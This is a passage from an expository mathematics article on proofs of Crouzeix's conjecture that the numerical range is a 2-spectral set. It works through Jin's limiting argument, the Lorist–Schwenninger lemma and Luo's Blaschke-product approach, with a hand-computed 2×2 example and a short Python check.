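| 2/3 | 3 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.33 |

When s is small, P̂ is close to I, but T∗T has so little weight in P̂ that this closeness barely constrains T. When s is near 1, the weight is large but the limit on P̂ is loose. Any s between about 0.22 and 0.78 gives a bound below 1 + √2, so most of the improvement over Crouzeix and Palencia does not depend on a careful choice of s, although reaching 2 does.

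Could a better estimate extract the constant 2 from the inequality at another scale? It could not, and the matrices tJ with t > 0 show why. Since (tJ)² = 0, the series stop after the term with k = 1, and the inequality at scale s reduces to a single number:

2(s − s²)t² · (1/(1 − s) − 1 − s²t²) ≥ 0.

This holds exactly when t² ≤ 1/(s(1 − s)). So 2.3J satisfies the inequality for s = ¼ even though its norm exceeds 2, but it doesn't satisfy the inequality for s = ½.

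### Approximating by matrices with distinct eigenvalues

Combined with the double-layer integral, the completion theorem proves the following. If B has distinct eigenvalues, Ω is a smooth convex region that contains W(B), and f is holomorphic near the closed region, then

‖f(B)‖ ≤ 2 · max |f(z)| over z in the closure of Ω.

Two differences from the conjecture remain. A general matrix A can have repeated eigenvalues, and the maximum should be taken over W(A), whose boundary can have corners or pass through eigenvalues. Jin deals with the repeated eigenvalues first.

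Matrices with n distinct eigenvalues lie arbitrarily close to any n × n matrix A. To prove this, Jin uses the discriminant of the characteristic polynomial, which is zero exactly when two eigenvalues coincide. The discriminant is a polynomial in the entries of the matrix. For example, it is (a − d)² + 4bc for [a b; c d]. It is not the zero polynomial, because it is nonzero for the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1, …, n. A nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on a whole ball, so every ball around A contains a matrix with distinct eigenvalues. One can also construct such a matrix by writing A as an upper triangular matrix in a suitable orthonormal basis and changing the diagonal entries slightly until they are all different.

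The matrix J shows both what goes wrong along the way and what does not. Take

B = [0 1; η 0]

for a small η > 0. Its eigenvalues are √η and −√η, with the eigenvectors (1, √η) and (1, −√η), and the factor ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ is 1/√η. With η = 0.000001 that is already 1,000, and it tends to infinity as B approaches J. The bound in the completion theorem does not contain this factor and is 2 for every η.

The numerical range is also much steadier than the eigenvalues. For a vector x of length one,

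x∗Bx = x∗Ax + x∗(B − A)x,

and the last term has modulus at most ‖B − A‖. That a numerical range lies in the disk around 0 whose radius is the norm is one of the few facts about it that Shapiro (2003) counts as obvious, in a set of notes on the subject. So each point of W(B) lies within ‖B − A‖ of a point of W(A). In the example with η = 0.000001 the norm of B − J is 0.000001 and the eigenvalues move by 0.001, a thousand times as far, but no point of W(B) is more than 0.000001 away from W(J).

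### Rounding off the numerical range

For the regions, Jin takes all points close to W(A):

Ω_ε = { z : the distance from z to W(A) is less than ε }.

This set is bounded, open and convex, and every eigenvalue of A lies inside it at a distance of at least ε from the boundary. Its boundary is smooth, even where W(A) has corners. For example, if W(A) is the triangle with corners 0, 1 and i, the boundary of Ω_ε consists of the three edges, shifted outward by ε, and three circular arcs of radius ε around the corners, which meet the edges tangentially. If A is Hermitian but not a multiple of I, W(A) is a segment and Ω_ε has the shape of a running track. If A is a multiple of I, W(A) is a point and Ω_ε is a disk. The proof doesn't need to treat any of these cases separately.

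To prove smoothness in general, let π(z) be the point of W(A) nearest to z. It is unique because W(A) is convex, and it depends continuously on z. Write d(z) for the distance from z to W(A). Moving from z to z + h changes the squared distance by an amount that one can trap between two expressions. Using π(z) as a candidate for the nearest point to z + h gives

d(z + h)² − d(z)² ≤ 2 Re((z − π(z))‾ h) + |h|²,

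where the bar denotes the complex conjugate of the bracket. Using π(z + h) as a candidate for the nearest point to z gives

d(z + h)² − d(z)² ≥ 2 Re((z + h − π(z + h))‾ h) − |h|².

As h tends to 0, π(z + h) tends to π(z), and the two bounds agree to first order. So d² is continuously differentiable, and its gradient is 2(z − π(z)), written as a complex number. On the boundary of Ω_ε the gradient has nonzero length 2ε, so by the implicit function theorem the boundary is a continuously differentiable curve. The outward normal at z is (z − π(z))/ε.

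Cauchy's formula requires a curve that goes around the region once. To get one, Jin picks a point c in W(A). The disk of radius ε around c lies in Ω_ε, so each ray from c crosses the boundary exactly once, and the angle of the ray can be the parameter t.

The curvature of the boundary may still jump. For the triangle, it is 0 on the edges and 1/ε on the arcs. Jin's double-layer integral still works with such jumps, but some other proofs need a smoother boundary. One of the two arguments in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* (2026) uses a conformal map that has to extend past the boundary, so it approximates W(A) from outside by strictly convex regions with real-analytic boundaries. The other argument, like Jin's, works with continuously differentiable boundaries.

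### The two limits and their order

Suppose f is holomorphic on a neighbourhood of W(A), and choose ε so small that this neighbourhood contains the closure of Ω_ε. Let m_ε be the maximum of |f| on that closure. If m_ε = 0, then f vanishes on Ω_ε and f(A) = 0, so assume m_ε > 0.

Keep ε fixed and choose matrices B₁, B₂, … with distinct eigenvalues that tend to A. As soon as ‖Bₖ − A‖ < ε/2, all of W(Bₖ) lies within ε/2 of W(A), and hence inside Ω_ε. The main step applies to Bₖ and the function f/m_ε, and gives

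‖f(Bₖ)‖ ≤ 2m_ε.

The right side does not depend on k. On the left, f(Bₖ) tends to f(A). For a polynomial this is clear, since matrix products and sums are continuous. For other functions it follows from Cauchy's formula on a fixed curve around the eigenvalues, where the resolvents of Bₖ converge uniformly to the resolvent of A. The result of the first limit is

‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2m_ε.

As ε tends to 0, m_ε tends to the maximum of |f| on W(A), because each point of the closure of Ω_ε is within ε of W(A) and f is uniformly continuous near W(A). This gives Jin's theorem for every square matrix A. For J and f(z) = z, m_ε is ½ + ε, so the bound is 1 + 2ε, which decreases to ‖J‖ = 1.

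Reversing the two limits breaks the argument. Suppose we fix B = [0 1; η 0] and shrink Ω_ε onto W(J), the disk of radius ½. The numerical range of B is an ellipse with semi-axes (1 + η)/2 and (1 − η)/2, so it sticks out of that disk by η/2 on either side. Once ε is below η/2, W(B) no longer fits inside Ω_ε. The density for B then fails to be positive semidefinite somewhere on the boundary, so the main step does not apply.

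W(B) only has to stay inside the region at every stage, so other arrangements also work. One could let ε and ‖Bₖ − A‖ shrink together, with ε = 2‖Bₖ − A‖. Or one could build the regions around W(B) instead of W(A), prove the bound for W(B) first, and let B tend to A at the end. This works because W(B) stays within ‖B − A‖ of W(A). The advantage of Jin's order is that the region and the maximum m_ε stay fixed during the first limit.

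Jin's method needs the approximation by matrices with distinct eigenvalues, but not every proof does. Lorist and Schwenninger never use an eigenbasis, so they work with A directly and need only the regions around W(A). *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant* (2026), another preprint from the weeks after Jin's, follows their argument with the same regions Ω_ε and notes that a single limit over these regions handles both eigenvalues on the boundary of W(A) and corners.

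The strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. For example, the function z/r has maximum modulus 1 on the disk of radius r > ½, and J/r has norm 1/r, which is less than 2 but tends to 2 as r tends to ½. More generally, *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* shows that ‖f(A)‖ < 2 when W(A) lies inside an open region with a smooth boundary and |f| = 1 on the whole boundary. After the limit, 2 can be the exact constant for a matrix, but *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant* proves that this happens only if the matrix's numerical range is a disk of positive radius.

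### Operators on infinite-dimensional spaces

Crouzeix's conjecture also has a version for bounded operators on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional analogue of the space of column vectors. The numerical range is defined the same way, with the inner product ⟨Ax, x⟩ in place of x∗Ax. It is still convex, but it need not be closed. For example, the diagonal operator with entries 0, ½, ⅔, ¾, … has numerical range [0, 1), because no weighted average of the entries reaches 1. So the bound has to use the supremum of |p| over W(A), which may not be a maximum.

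Several steps of the matrix proof do not carry over directly to operators on an infinite-dimensional space. Such an operator may have no eigenvalues, and therefore no eigenbasis, and the Hermitian operator P̂ may have no eigenvector on which to test the inequality. Jin instead reduces the operator case to the matrix case by a standard argument that Crouzeix used in 2007.

Let p be a polynomial of degree d and x a vector of length one. Let M be the space spanned by

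x, Ax, A²x, …, Aᵈx.

The subspace M has dimension at most d + 1. Let A_x be the operator on M that applies A and then projects orthogonally back onto M. In an orthonormal basis of M, A_x is a square matrix.

A_x has two useful properties. First, A_xᵏx = Aᵏx for every k up to d. Starting from x, each application of A gives the next vector in the list, which lies in M, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Therefore p(A_x)x = p(A)x. Second, W(A_x) is contained in W(A). If u is a unit vector in M, then ⟨A_xu, u⟩ = ⟨Au, u⟩, because the projection removes only a part of Au that is orthogonal to u.

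Applying the matrix theorem to A_x gives

‖p(A)x‖ = ‖p(A_x)x‖ ≤ ‖p(A_x)‖ ≤ 2 · sup |p(z)| over z in W(A).

The right side does not depend on x, so it also bounds ‖p(A)‖.

For example, let A be the shift operator, which sends (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …), and let x = (1, 0, 0, …). Then M consists of the sequences that vanish after the first d + 1 places, and A_x moves each entry one place along and drops the last one. The first d powers of A and A_x agree on x, but A_xᵈ⁺¹x is zero while Aᵈ⁺¹x has length one, so M is just large enough for a polynomial of degree d.

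This argument works only because the constant is the same for matrices of all sizes. A_x can have size up to d + 1, so a constant that grew with the size of the matrix would also grow with the degree of the polynomial. A proof of the conjecture for matrices up to some fixed size would give the operator bound only for polynomials of low degree.

Jin approximates a function f that is not a polynomial by polynomials, because no finite list of powers determines f(A)x and so the compression cannot handle f directly. Let K be the closure of W(A). It is compact and convex and contains the spectrum of A, the set of numbers z for which zI − A has no bounded inverse. If f is holomorphic near K, then some slightly larger closed convex set lies in the region where f is holomorphic. A convex set has no holes, so by Runge's theorem there are polynomials pⱼ that converge to f uniformly on this larger set.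 (On a ring around 0, which has a hole, no sequence of polynomials converges uniformly to 1/z.) Cauchy's formula on a curve between K and the boundary of the larger set shows that pⱼ(A) tends to f(A), and taking limits in the bound for pⱼ gives the bound for f. Every rational function without poles on K is holomorphic near K, so K is a 2-spectral set for A.

Lorist and Schwenninger also reduce the theorem on the numerical range to matrices, although their central lemma holds on any Hilbert space. The lemma requires a vector that the operator stretches by a factor equal to the operator's norm, and in infinite dimensions such a vector may not exist. They obtain one by using an ultrapower, a larger Hilbert space whose vectors come from bounded sequences of vectors in the original space. In the ultrapower, a sequence of unit vectors whose stretching factors approach the norm becomes a single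 vector, which the extended operator stretches by exactly the norm.

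## The proof run on a two-by-two matrix

The matrix

B = [0.6 1.6; 0 −0.6]

is small enough to take through the whole proof by hand. Its norm is 1.8, which is close enough to 2 to put some strain on the inequalities. For the region Ω we take the open unit disk, where every companion term has an explicit formula.

### The ellipse and the boundary integral

In *A short proof of the elliptical range theorem*, Lakos (2022) shows that for b, c ≥ 0 the numerical range of [c 2b; 0 −c] is a filled ellipse with half-axes √(b² + c²) and b. The matrix B has c = 0.6 and b = 0.8, so the half-axes are 1 and 0.8. The ellipse touches the unit circle at 1 and −1, and the unit vector x = (2, 1)/√5 gives x∗Bx = 1.

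The main step of the proof needs W(B) inside the open disk, so strictly one should work with tB for t < 1 and let t tend to 1 at the end. Everything below depends continuously on t, and we set t = 1 from the start. (For t = 0.99 the norm is 1.782.)

Since B² = 0.36 I, the resolvent is R = (γI + B)/(γ² − 0.36). At γ = 1 the density is

D = (1/π) [2.5 1.25; 1.25 0.625].

Its determinant is 0 and its trace is positive, so it is positive semidefinite with one eigenvalue equal to 0, as expected at a point of contact. We can check the total mass numerically by replacing the integral with a sum over N equally spaced points. For even N, the sum is exactly 2/(1 − 0.6ᴺ) times I, which is already about 2.00007 I for N = 20.

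### The function z

On the unit disk, 2Φ(h) = h(B) + h(0)I. For f(z) = z all the powers zᵏ vanish at 0, so there is no correction term:

H(w) = (I − wB)⁻¹ = (I + wB)/(1 − 0.36w²).

We have H(0) = I. The eigenvalues of Re B are 1 and −1, so for real w the eigenvalues of Re H(w) are (1 + w)/(1 − 0.36w²) and (1 − w)/(1 − 0.36w²). Both are positive for |w| < 1.

For the Gramians it helps to use the orthonormal vectors e = (1, 3)/√10 and e′ = (3, −1)/√10. A short multiplication gives Be = 1.8e′ and Be′ = 0.2e. The vectors e, Be, B²e, B³e therefore have lengths 1, 1.8, 0.36 and 0.648, and

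e∗P̂e = 1 + 1.8²/4 + 0.36²/16 + 0.648²/64 + … ≈ 1.825.

The sums also have closed forms, because the even powers of B are multiples of I:

P̂ = (I + B∗B/4)/0.9919 and Q̂ = (I + B∗B/2)/0.9676.

Both e and e′ are eigenvectors of all the matrices involved.

| Matrix | Eigenvalue at e | Eigenvalue at e′ |
|---|---|---|
| B∗B | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| P̂ | 1.825 | 1.018 |
| Q̂ | 2.708 | 1.054 |
| Ŷ = Q̂ − P̂ | 0.883 | 0.036 |

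Now go through the inequalities in the order of the proof:

- 4Ŷ − ŶP̂ − P̂Ŷ ⪰ 0. The eigenvalues are 0.309 and 0.071.
- Ŷ ⪰ P̂ − I. At e this is 0.883 ≥ 0.825, and at e′ it is 0.036 ≥ 0.018.
- P̂ ⪯ 2I. The larger eigenvalue is 1.825.
- ¼B∗B ⪯ P̂ − I. At e this is 0.81 ≤ 0.825, and at e′ it is 0.01 ≤ 0.018.

Using the actual value 1.825 in the last inequality instead of the general limit 2 gives ‖B‖ ≤ 1.816. So dropping all the later terms of P̂ loosens the bound very little here. Most of the gap between 1.8 and 2 comes from replacing 1.825 by 2.

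There is one trap for anyone who programs this. The unit eigenvectors of B are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), so

G = [1 −0.8; −0.8 1].

P̂ has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹P, where P is the matrix with entries Gᵢⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4). P itself has different eigenvalues, 1.833 and 0.365. The difference between 1.833 and P̂'s eigenvalue 1.825 is not due to rounding.

### A function with a correction term

With f(z) = z there is nothing to cancel. For a proper test of the sampling step, take

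f(z) = (z + ½)/(1 + z/2),

which maps the unit disk onto itself and has f(0) = ½. Its values at 0.6 and −0.6 are λ₁ = 11/13 and λ₂ = −1/7. The upper right entry of T = f(B) is 1.6 · (λ₁ − λ₂)/1.2 = 120/91, so

T ≈ [0.846 1.319; 0 −0.143].

The singular values of T are 11/7 and 1/13, so ‖T‖ ≈ 1.571.

The companion of fᵏ is now the constant 1/2ᵏ, and the correction is the sum of (w/2)ᵏ over k ≥ 1, times I:

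H(w) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + (w/2)/(1 − w/2) · I.

Without the correction, the real part would not always be positive semidefinite. The numerical range of T reaches 107/91 ≈ 1.176 on the real axis, so Re (I − wT)⁻¹ has a negative eigenvalue for real w between about 0.85 and 1.

The eigenvectors of T are those of B, and G is the same as before. The sample points are w₁ = 11/26 ≈ 0.423 and w₂ = −1/14 ≈ −0.071, where the correction has the values ψ₁(w₁) = 11/41 ≈ 0.268 and ψ₂(w₂) = −1/29 ≈ −0.034. The matrix P is about

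P = [1.218 −0.777; −0.777 1.005].

Choose u = (1, 0). Then Pu is the first column of P, and the vector at the origin is

v = −G⁻¹Pu ≈ (−1.658, −0.550).

Because u₂ = 0, only the samples at w₁ and the origin remain. The correction adds 2 · 0.268 · 1.218 ≈ 0.654 to the pairing of the sample at w₁ with itself. It adds a total of 2 · 0.268 · (Gv)₁ ≈ −0.654 to the two pairings of that sample with the one at the origin, since (Gv)₁ = −1.218. The two contributions cancel, but without the sample at the origin the 0.654 would remain.

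The whole kernel sum has three parts, with the correction included:

4.448 − 7.425 + 3.185 ≈ 0.208.

They come from pairing w₁ with itself, w₁ with the origin in both orders, and the origin with itself. The algebraic formula u∗(4Y − YG⁻¹P − PG⁻¹Y)u, which does not contain ψ, also gives 0.208.

With u = (1, 1) both unknown values take part. The correction contributes 0.221 without the origin and nothing with it. The following lines of Python compute the complete sum for any u and any values of ψ:

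```python
import numpy as np
lam = np.array([11/13, -1/7])
G = np.array([[1, -0.8], [-0.8, 1]])
w = lam/2
P = G/(1 - np.outer(lam, lam)/4)

def total(u, psi):
    v = -np.linalg.solve(G, P @ u)
    K = G/(1 - np.outer(w, lam)) + psi[:, None]*G
    return (u @ ((K + K.T)/(1 - np.outer(w, w))) @ u
            + 2*u @ (K + G) @ v + 2*v @ G @ v)

print(total(np.array([1, 1]), np.array([11/41, -1/29])))
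```

The result is about 0.213. Replacing the two values of ψ with 0 and 0, or with 5 and −3, does not change it.

The Gramians P̂ and Ŷ for this T do not commute, unlike those for B. The eigenvalues of P̂ are about 1.722 and 1.002. For the unit eigenvector e belonging to 1.722, e∗Ŷe is about 1.05, so the eigenvector test becomes (2 − 1.722) · 1.05 ≥ 0, which holds. The actual P̂ gives the bound ‖T‖ ≤ 1.699, while the true norm is 1.571.

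### Shrinking the eigenvalues

Now replace 0.6 by ε, with 0 < ε < 1, and keep the ellipse in contact with the circle:

B_ε = [ε 2√(1 − ε²); 0 −ε].

*The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* uses this family, again scaled by t, to show that even matrices with distinct eigenvalues require the constant 2. The numerical range has half-axes 1 and √(1 − ε²), and the norm is 1 + √(1 − ε²), which tends to 2 as ε tends to 0.

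Since B_ε² = ε²I, the closed forms carry over. With f(z) = z, the largest eigenvalue of P̂ is

α = (1 + ‖B_ε‖²/4)/(1 − ε⁴/16).

Let y be the eigenvalue of Ŷ for the same eigenvector. The last three columns of the table give the difference between the two sides of each of the inequalities α ≤ 2, y ≥ α − 1 and ‖B_ε‖²/4 ≤ α − 1.

| ε | ‖B_ε‖ | α | 2 − α | y − (α − 1) | (α − 1) − ‖B_ε‖²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
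| 0.6 | 1.8000 | 1.8248 | 0.1752 | 0.0582 | 0.0148 |
| 0.3 | 1.9539 | 1.9555 | 0.0445 | 0.0039 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 1.9950 | 1.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

All the gaps close as ε → 0, but at different rates. For small ε, 2 − α is about ε²/2, while the other two gaps are about ε⁴/2 and ε⁴/8. The last two inequalities come from discarding or comparing terms with k ≥ 2, which contain B_ε², whose norm is ε². The sampling inequality at the eigenvector is 2y(2 − α) ≥ 0, and its left side is about ε². In the limit, α = 2, y = 1 and every inequality is an equality.

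The contact at the scale ½ is special. At a general scale s, the limit on the eigenvalues of P̂ is 1/(1 − s) instead of 2. For the original B with s = ⅔, the largest eigenvalue is 2.504 and the limit is 3. As ε tends to 0, the largest eigenvalue tends to 1 + 4s², and the remaining gap is

1/(1 − s) − 1 − 4s² = s(1 − 2s)²/(1 − s).

This is zero only for s = ½. At any other scale some room remains even in the limit.

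The eigenvectors become parallel as ε tends to 0. For unit eigenvectors, the factor ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ is (1 + √(1 − ε²))/ε, which is 3 for ε = 0.6 and about 20 for ε = 0.1. Åhag and colleagues prove that if matrices with eigenbases have best constants tending to 2, then this factor tends to infinity for every choice of eigenvectors.

They also show that near-equality forces a particular shape. If |f| ≤ 1 on W(A), with maximum 1, and ‖f(A)‖ ≥ 2 − δ for a small enough δ, then f(A) is within 8√δ of a matrix that splits off the block [0 2; 0 0] in a suitable orthonormal basis. For ε = 0.1 we have δ ≈ 0.005, and the guaranteed distance is about 0.57. The actual distance is far smaller. In a suitable orthonormal basis B_ε becomes

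[0 1 + √(1 − ε²); 1 − √(1 − ε²) 0],

which differs from [0 2; 0 0] by a matrix of norm 1 − √(1 − ε²). That is δ itself.

### Which mistakes the numbers would reveal

If the sampling inequality had 3Ŷ instead of 4Ŷ, the eigenvalue at e for the original B and f(z) = z would be 0.883 · (3 − 2 · 1.825) ≈ −0.57, which would reveal the mistake. A coefficient of 3.7 would pass, because the smallest coefficient that works for this matrix is 2 · 1.825 = 3.65. At ε = 0.1 that minimum rises to 3.99, so it is worth running the check with small ε as well as with ε = 0.6.

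Mistakes that weaken the inequality need a different test. With 5Ŷ, the inequality would still hold for every matrix here, but it would be too weak to give the constant 2. Finding this mistake requires comparing the formula with the kernel sum computed directly from H. Both must give 0.208.

A wrong sign in v is harder to see. The Herglotz lemma holds for every vector at the origin, so v = +G⁻¹Pu also gives a nonnegative total, about 15.06 for u = (1, 0), and checking positivity alone would miss the error. Changing the values of ψ reveals it, because with the wrong sign the total changes too.

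On the disk the correction is a multiple of I, so the order of Ψ and G makes no difference. In general it can matter. On the ellipse W(B), for example, the companion of z is z/9, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ begin with w/15 and −w/15, so the order matters. Running the program with unequal values of ψ tests the cancellation for this situation without computing a new boundary integral.

An error can also go unnoticed when f(z) = z. P̂ and Ŷ commute in this case, so wrongly cancelling Ŷ from both sides of the matrix inequality would still give the right answer. The other function avoids this problem because its Gramians do not commute.

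*What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix's Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, says the problem suited an automated search partly because intermediate claims are easy to test on finite matrices. Such tests are good at eliminating false claims but give much weaker support for a general statement, even when run on thousands of random 2 × 2 matrices.

For instance, a proof that assumed the sign condition m ≥ 0 from the work on extremal pairs would pass every such check when the region is the interior of W(A), but Lorist and Schwenninger note that the condition fails for some 3 × 3 matrices. Calculations with a fixed B also cannot confirm that the correction is diagonal for every convex region, or that the limits in the last step are taken in a valid order. A reader has to check those two points in the general argument.

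## A second proof and what the two share

Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger, of Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente, posted their own proof on 4 August 2026, eight days after Jin's preprint. Their proof starts from the same boundary integral but uses no eigenbasis, sample points or approximation by matrices with distinct eigenvalues. The new part is a lemma about a single operator, which they prove in less than a page.

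### The lemma

Let T be an operator on a Hilbert space H. Suppose that there are a second Hilbert space K, an isometry V from H to K (a linear map that preserves lengths) and a contraction Q on K (an operator of norm at most 1). For n = 1, 2, 3, … put

Eₙ = 2V∗(Q∗)ⁿV − (T∗)ⁿ.

If every Eₙ commutes with T, and the norms ‖Eₙ‖ stay below some common bound, then ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

If all the Eₙ are zero, then T∗ = 2V∗Q∗V. None of V, Q∗ and V∗ lengthens a vector, so ‖T‖ ≤ 2. In this case, the pair V and Q is called a 2-dilation of T. The lemma lets the powers of T∗ deviate from this pattern by the errors Eₙ, and ‖T‖ ≤ 2 still holds however large their common bound is.

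Two examples with ‖T‖ = 3 show that both conditions on the errors are needed. In each, K = H, V = I and Q = 0, so Eₙ = −(T∗)ⁿ. For the 1 × 1 matrix T = 3, the errors −3ⁿ commute with T but have no common bound. For T = 3J, with J = [0 1; 0 0], the only nonzero error is E₁ = −3J∗, so the errors are bounded, but J∗ does not commute with J.

### The proof of the lemma

Let κ = ‖T‖ and assume κ > 1, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. Let x be a vector of length one with T∗Tx = κ²x, which means that T stretches x by the full factor κ. The proof follows the numbers

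mₙ = Re⟨EₙTⁿx, x⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is b∗a for columns. These numbers are bounded. The errors are bounded by assumption, and so are the powers of T, because (T∗)ⁿ = 2V∗(Q∗)ⁿV − Eₙ.

First compare mₙ with mₙ₊₁. Since T commutes with the errors, Tⁿ can move to the left:

κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ = Re⟨Tⁿ(κEₙ − Eₙ₊₁T)x, x⟩.

Now insert the definition of the errors. The powers of T∗ contribute (T∗)ⁿ⁺¹Tx − κ(T∗)ⁿx, which equals κ(κ − 1)(T∗)ⁿx because T∗Tx = κ²x. The other terms combine into −2V∗(Q∗)ⁿu, where

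u = Q∗VTx − κVx.

This error vector u is the same for every n. Write yₙ = (T∗)ⁿx and zₙ = V∗(Q∗)ⁿu. Then

κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ = κ(κ − 1)‖yₙ‖² − 2 Re⟨zₙ, yₙ⟩.

We know little about yₙ, but completing the square removes it. The right side equals

κ(κ − 1)‖yₙ − zₙ/(κ(κ − 1))‖² − ‖zₙ‖²/(κ(κ − 1)).

The first term is nonnegative, and ‖zₙ‖ ≤ ‖u‖ because V∗ and Q∗ do not lengthen vectors. Therefore

κmₙ − mₙ₊₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)) for every n.

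Next, multiply the n-th of these inequalities by κ¹⁻ⁿ and add them all up. On the left, the first two terms are κm₁ − m₂ and m₂ − m₃/κ, and each later term cancels part of the one before it. The part left over after N terms is mₙ₊₁/κⁿ⁻¹ with n = N, which tends to 0 because the mₙ are bounded and κ > 1. Only κm₁ survives. The weights on the right add up to κ/(κ − 1), so

κm₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ − 1)².

The last ingredient is an upper bound on u. Expand its squared length:

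‖u‖² = ‖Q∗VTx‖² + κ² − 2κ Re⟨V∗Q∗VTx, x⟩.

The first term is at most κ². In the last term, replace 2V∗Q∗V by E₁ + T∗, which gives κ(m₁ + κ²). Hence

‖u‖² ≤ 2κ² − κm₁ − κ³.

Using the lower bound for κm₁ here leaves

‖u‖² · (1 − 1/(κ − 1)²) ≤ κ²(2 − κ).

If κ were greater than 2, the left side would be nonnegative and the right side negative. So κ ≤ 2.

A hypothetical case shows how a contradiction arises when κ exceeds 2. Suppose κ = 2.2 and m₁ = −0.5. The upper bound gives ‖u‖² ≤ 0.132, and the comparison of neighbouring terms becomes mₙ₊₁ ≤ 2.2mₙ + 0.05. So m₂ is at most −1.05, m₃ at most −2.26 and m₄ at most −4.92. The sequence tends to minus infinity, which contradicts its boundedness. A negative m₁ had blocked the earlier attempts to reach 2, but here it starts the decrease that leads to the contradiction.

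### Where V, Q and Eₙ come from

Let Ω be a smooth convex region containing W(A), let f satisfy |f| ≤ 1 on its closure, and put T = f(A). The double-layer density D is positive semidefinite at every boundary point, so it has a positive semidefinite square root. For a vector x, let Vx be the vector-valued function

(1/√2) D(t)^(1/2) x

on the boundary. Its squared length, integrated along the curve, is ½ ∫ x∗D(t)x dt. The density has total mass 2I, so this is ‖x‖², and V is an isometry. Lorist and Schwenninger describe this use of the normalisation Φ(1) = I as new.

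Q multiplies a function on the boundary by f. It is a contraction because |f| ≤ 1, and Qⁿ multiplies by fⁿ. Therefore

V∗QⁿV = ½ ∫ f(γ(t))ⁿ D(t) dt = Φ(fⁿ).

The matrix V∗(Q∗)ⁿV is the adjoint of Φ(fⁿ). Taking adjoints in the identity 2Φ(fⁿ) = Tⁿ + gₙ(A)∗ and subtracting (T∗)ⁿ gives

Eₙ = gₙ(A).

So the errors are the companion functions, evaluated at A. They commute with T because both are functions of the same matrix.

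The uniform bound follows easily from Cauchy's formula. If the boundary has length L and lies at distance δ from W(A), then ‖gₙ(A)‖ ≤ L/(2πδ) for every n. This estimate was too weak for f(A) itself, but it is enough here because the lemma's conclusion doesn't involve the bound on the errors. Shrinking the region onto W(A) then completes the proof for matrices.

We can quickly test the inequality on the example worked out above for Jin's proof, with B = [0.6 1.6; 0 −0.6] and f(z) = (z + ½)/(1 + z/2). On the unit disk the companion of fⁿ is the constant 1/2ⁿ, so Eₙ = I/2ⁿ. The norm of T is 11/7, and x is (7, 11)/√170. Here m₁ ≈ 0.370, m₂ ≈ 0.160 and ‖u‖² ≈ 0.477, so the inequality for n = 1 becomes 0.421 ≥ −0.532.

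### What each further power contributes

The proof uses infinitely many powers of f. Stopping after N of them shows how much each one adds. If κ > 2, put

dₙ = mₙ + ‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)²).

The comparison of neighbouring terms becomes dₙ₊₁ ≤ κdₙ, and the upper bound on u gives d₁ ≤ −κ(κ − 2). Since mₙ ≤ dₙ, it follows that

mₙ ≤ −(κ − 2)κⁿ.

Let f and x be an extremal pair. The companion bound |gₙ| ≤ 1 from Crouzeix and Palencia and the averaging property that Bickel and colleagues proved together give mₙ ≥ −1. So κ can exceed 2 only if (κ − 2)κⁿ ≤ 1 for every power n used, and the largest n gives the strictest condition.

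| Powers of f used | Resulting bound on κ |
|---|---|
| f | 2.414 |
| f, f² | 2.206 |
| up to f³ | 2.107 |
| up to f⁵ | 2.029 |
| up to f¹⁰ | 2.001 |

The first row is 1 + √2. With all powers available, any fixed lower bound on the mₙ can replace −1, because (κ − 2)κⁿ eventually exceeds every constant. The full proof therefore does not need the companion bound.

### The same ingredients in a different order

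Both proofs keep the old integral and use the identities for all powers of f together. Jin combines them in the generating function H(w), while Lorist and Schwenninger add up inequalities with the weights κ¹⁻ⁿ. For κ close to 2, these weights roughly halve from one power to the next, like the weights 1/2ᵏ in Jin's larger Gramian. Jin fixes the scale ½ in advance, whereas the ratio 1/κ in the second proof comes from the norm being studied.

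Both proofs also depend on the companion being a function of the same matrix as T. In Jin's proof, this means that gₖ(B)∗ commutes with T∗. Jin also needs the correction to be diagonal in an eigenbasis of B∗, so that each sample contains only one unknown number. The second proof needs only commutation. Its lemma therefore applies to J itself, which has no eigenbasis, because the errors gₙ(J) commute with f(J).

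Jin chooses the vector at the origin to cancel the unknown part exactly, and the completion theorem puts no bound on that part's size. The second proof instead keeps the unknown part in the numbers mₙ and shows that these would be unbounded if κ were greater than 2. This argument requires a bound on the errors but no auxiliary matrix, so neither theorem simply contains the other.

Jin's argument uses more algebra, but it gives the inequality P̂ ⪯ 2I, which also restricts how far T² and the higher powers can stretch a vector. The lemma bounds only the norm of T. Its proof works with a single vector x, while Jin's inequality holds for every u at once.

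Both proofs get below 1 + √2 by using the multiplicative relation between f, f² and f³, not by improving the bound on any one companion. Neither uses Crouzeix and Palencia's bound |g| ≤ 1.

Because the lemma holds on any Hilbert space, Badea and colleagues can combine the two methods in a proof that doesn't reduce the problem to matrices. They take the isometry V and the unitary operator U that represent Jin's H(w), and apply the lemma to T∗ instead of sampling. The errors are now gₙ(A)∗, which commute with T∗. The proof requires the real part of H to be positive, but it uses neither a density on a curve nor eigenvectors of T.

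### Luo's two proofs

Qinyu Luo, who works at ByteDance in Beijing, released two further proofs separately and combined them on 28 August in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem*. Both begin by replacing the given polynomial p. Luo divides p by its maximum modulus on the closure of Ω, then constructs a function f that has |f| = 1 on the whole boundary and gives the same matrix as the scaled polynomial when applied to A. The function f is a conformal map of Ω onto the unit disk followed by a finite Blaschke product, whose degree is at most that of the minimal polynomial of A. A version of an algorithm that Issai Schur published in 1917 makes f agree with the scaled polynomial at each eigenvalue, including as many derivatives as a repeated eigenvalue requires. So this proof, too, does not need nearby matrices with distinct eigenvalues.

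As before, let T = f(A), κ = ‖T‖ and T∗Tx = κ²x, and put y = Tx/κ.

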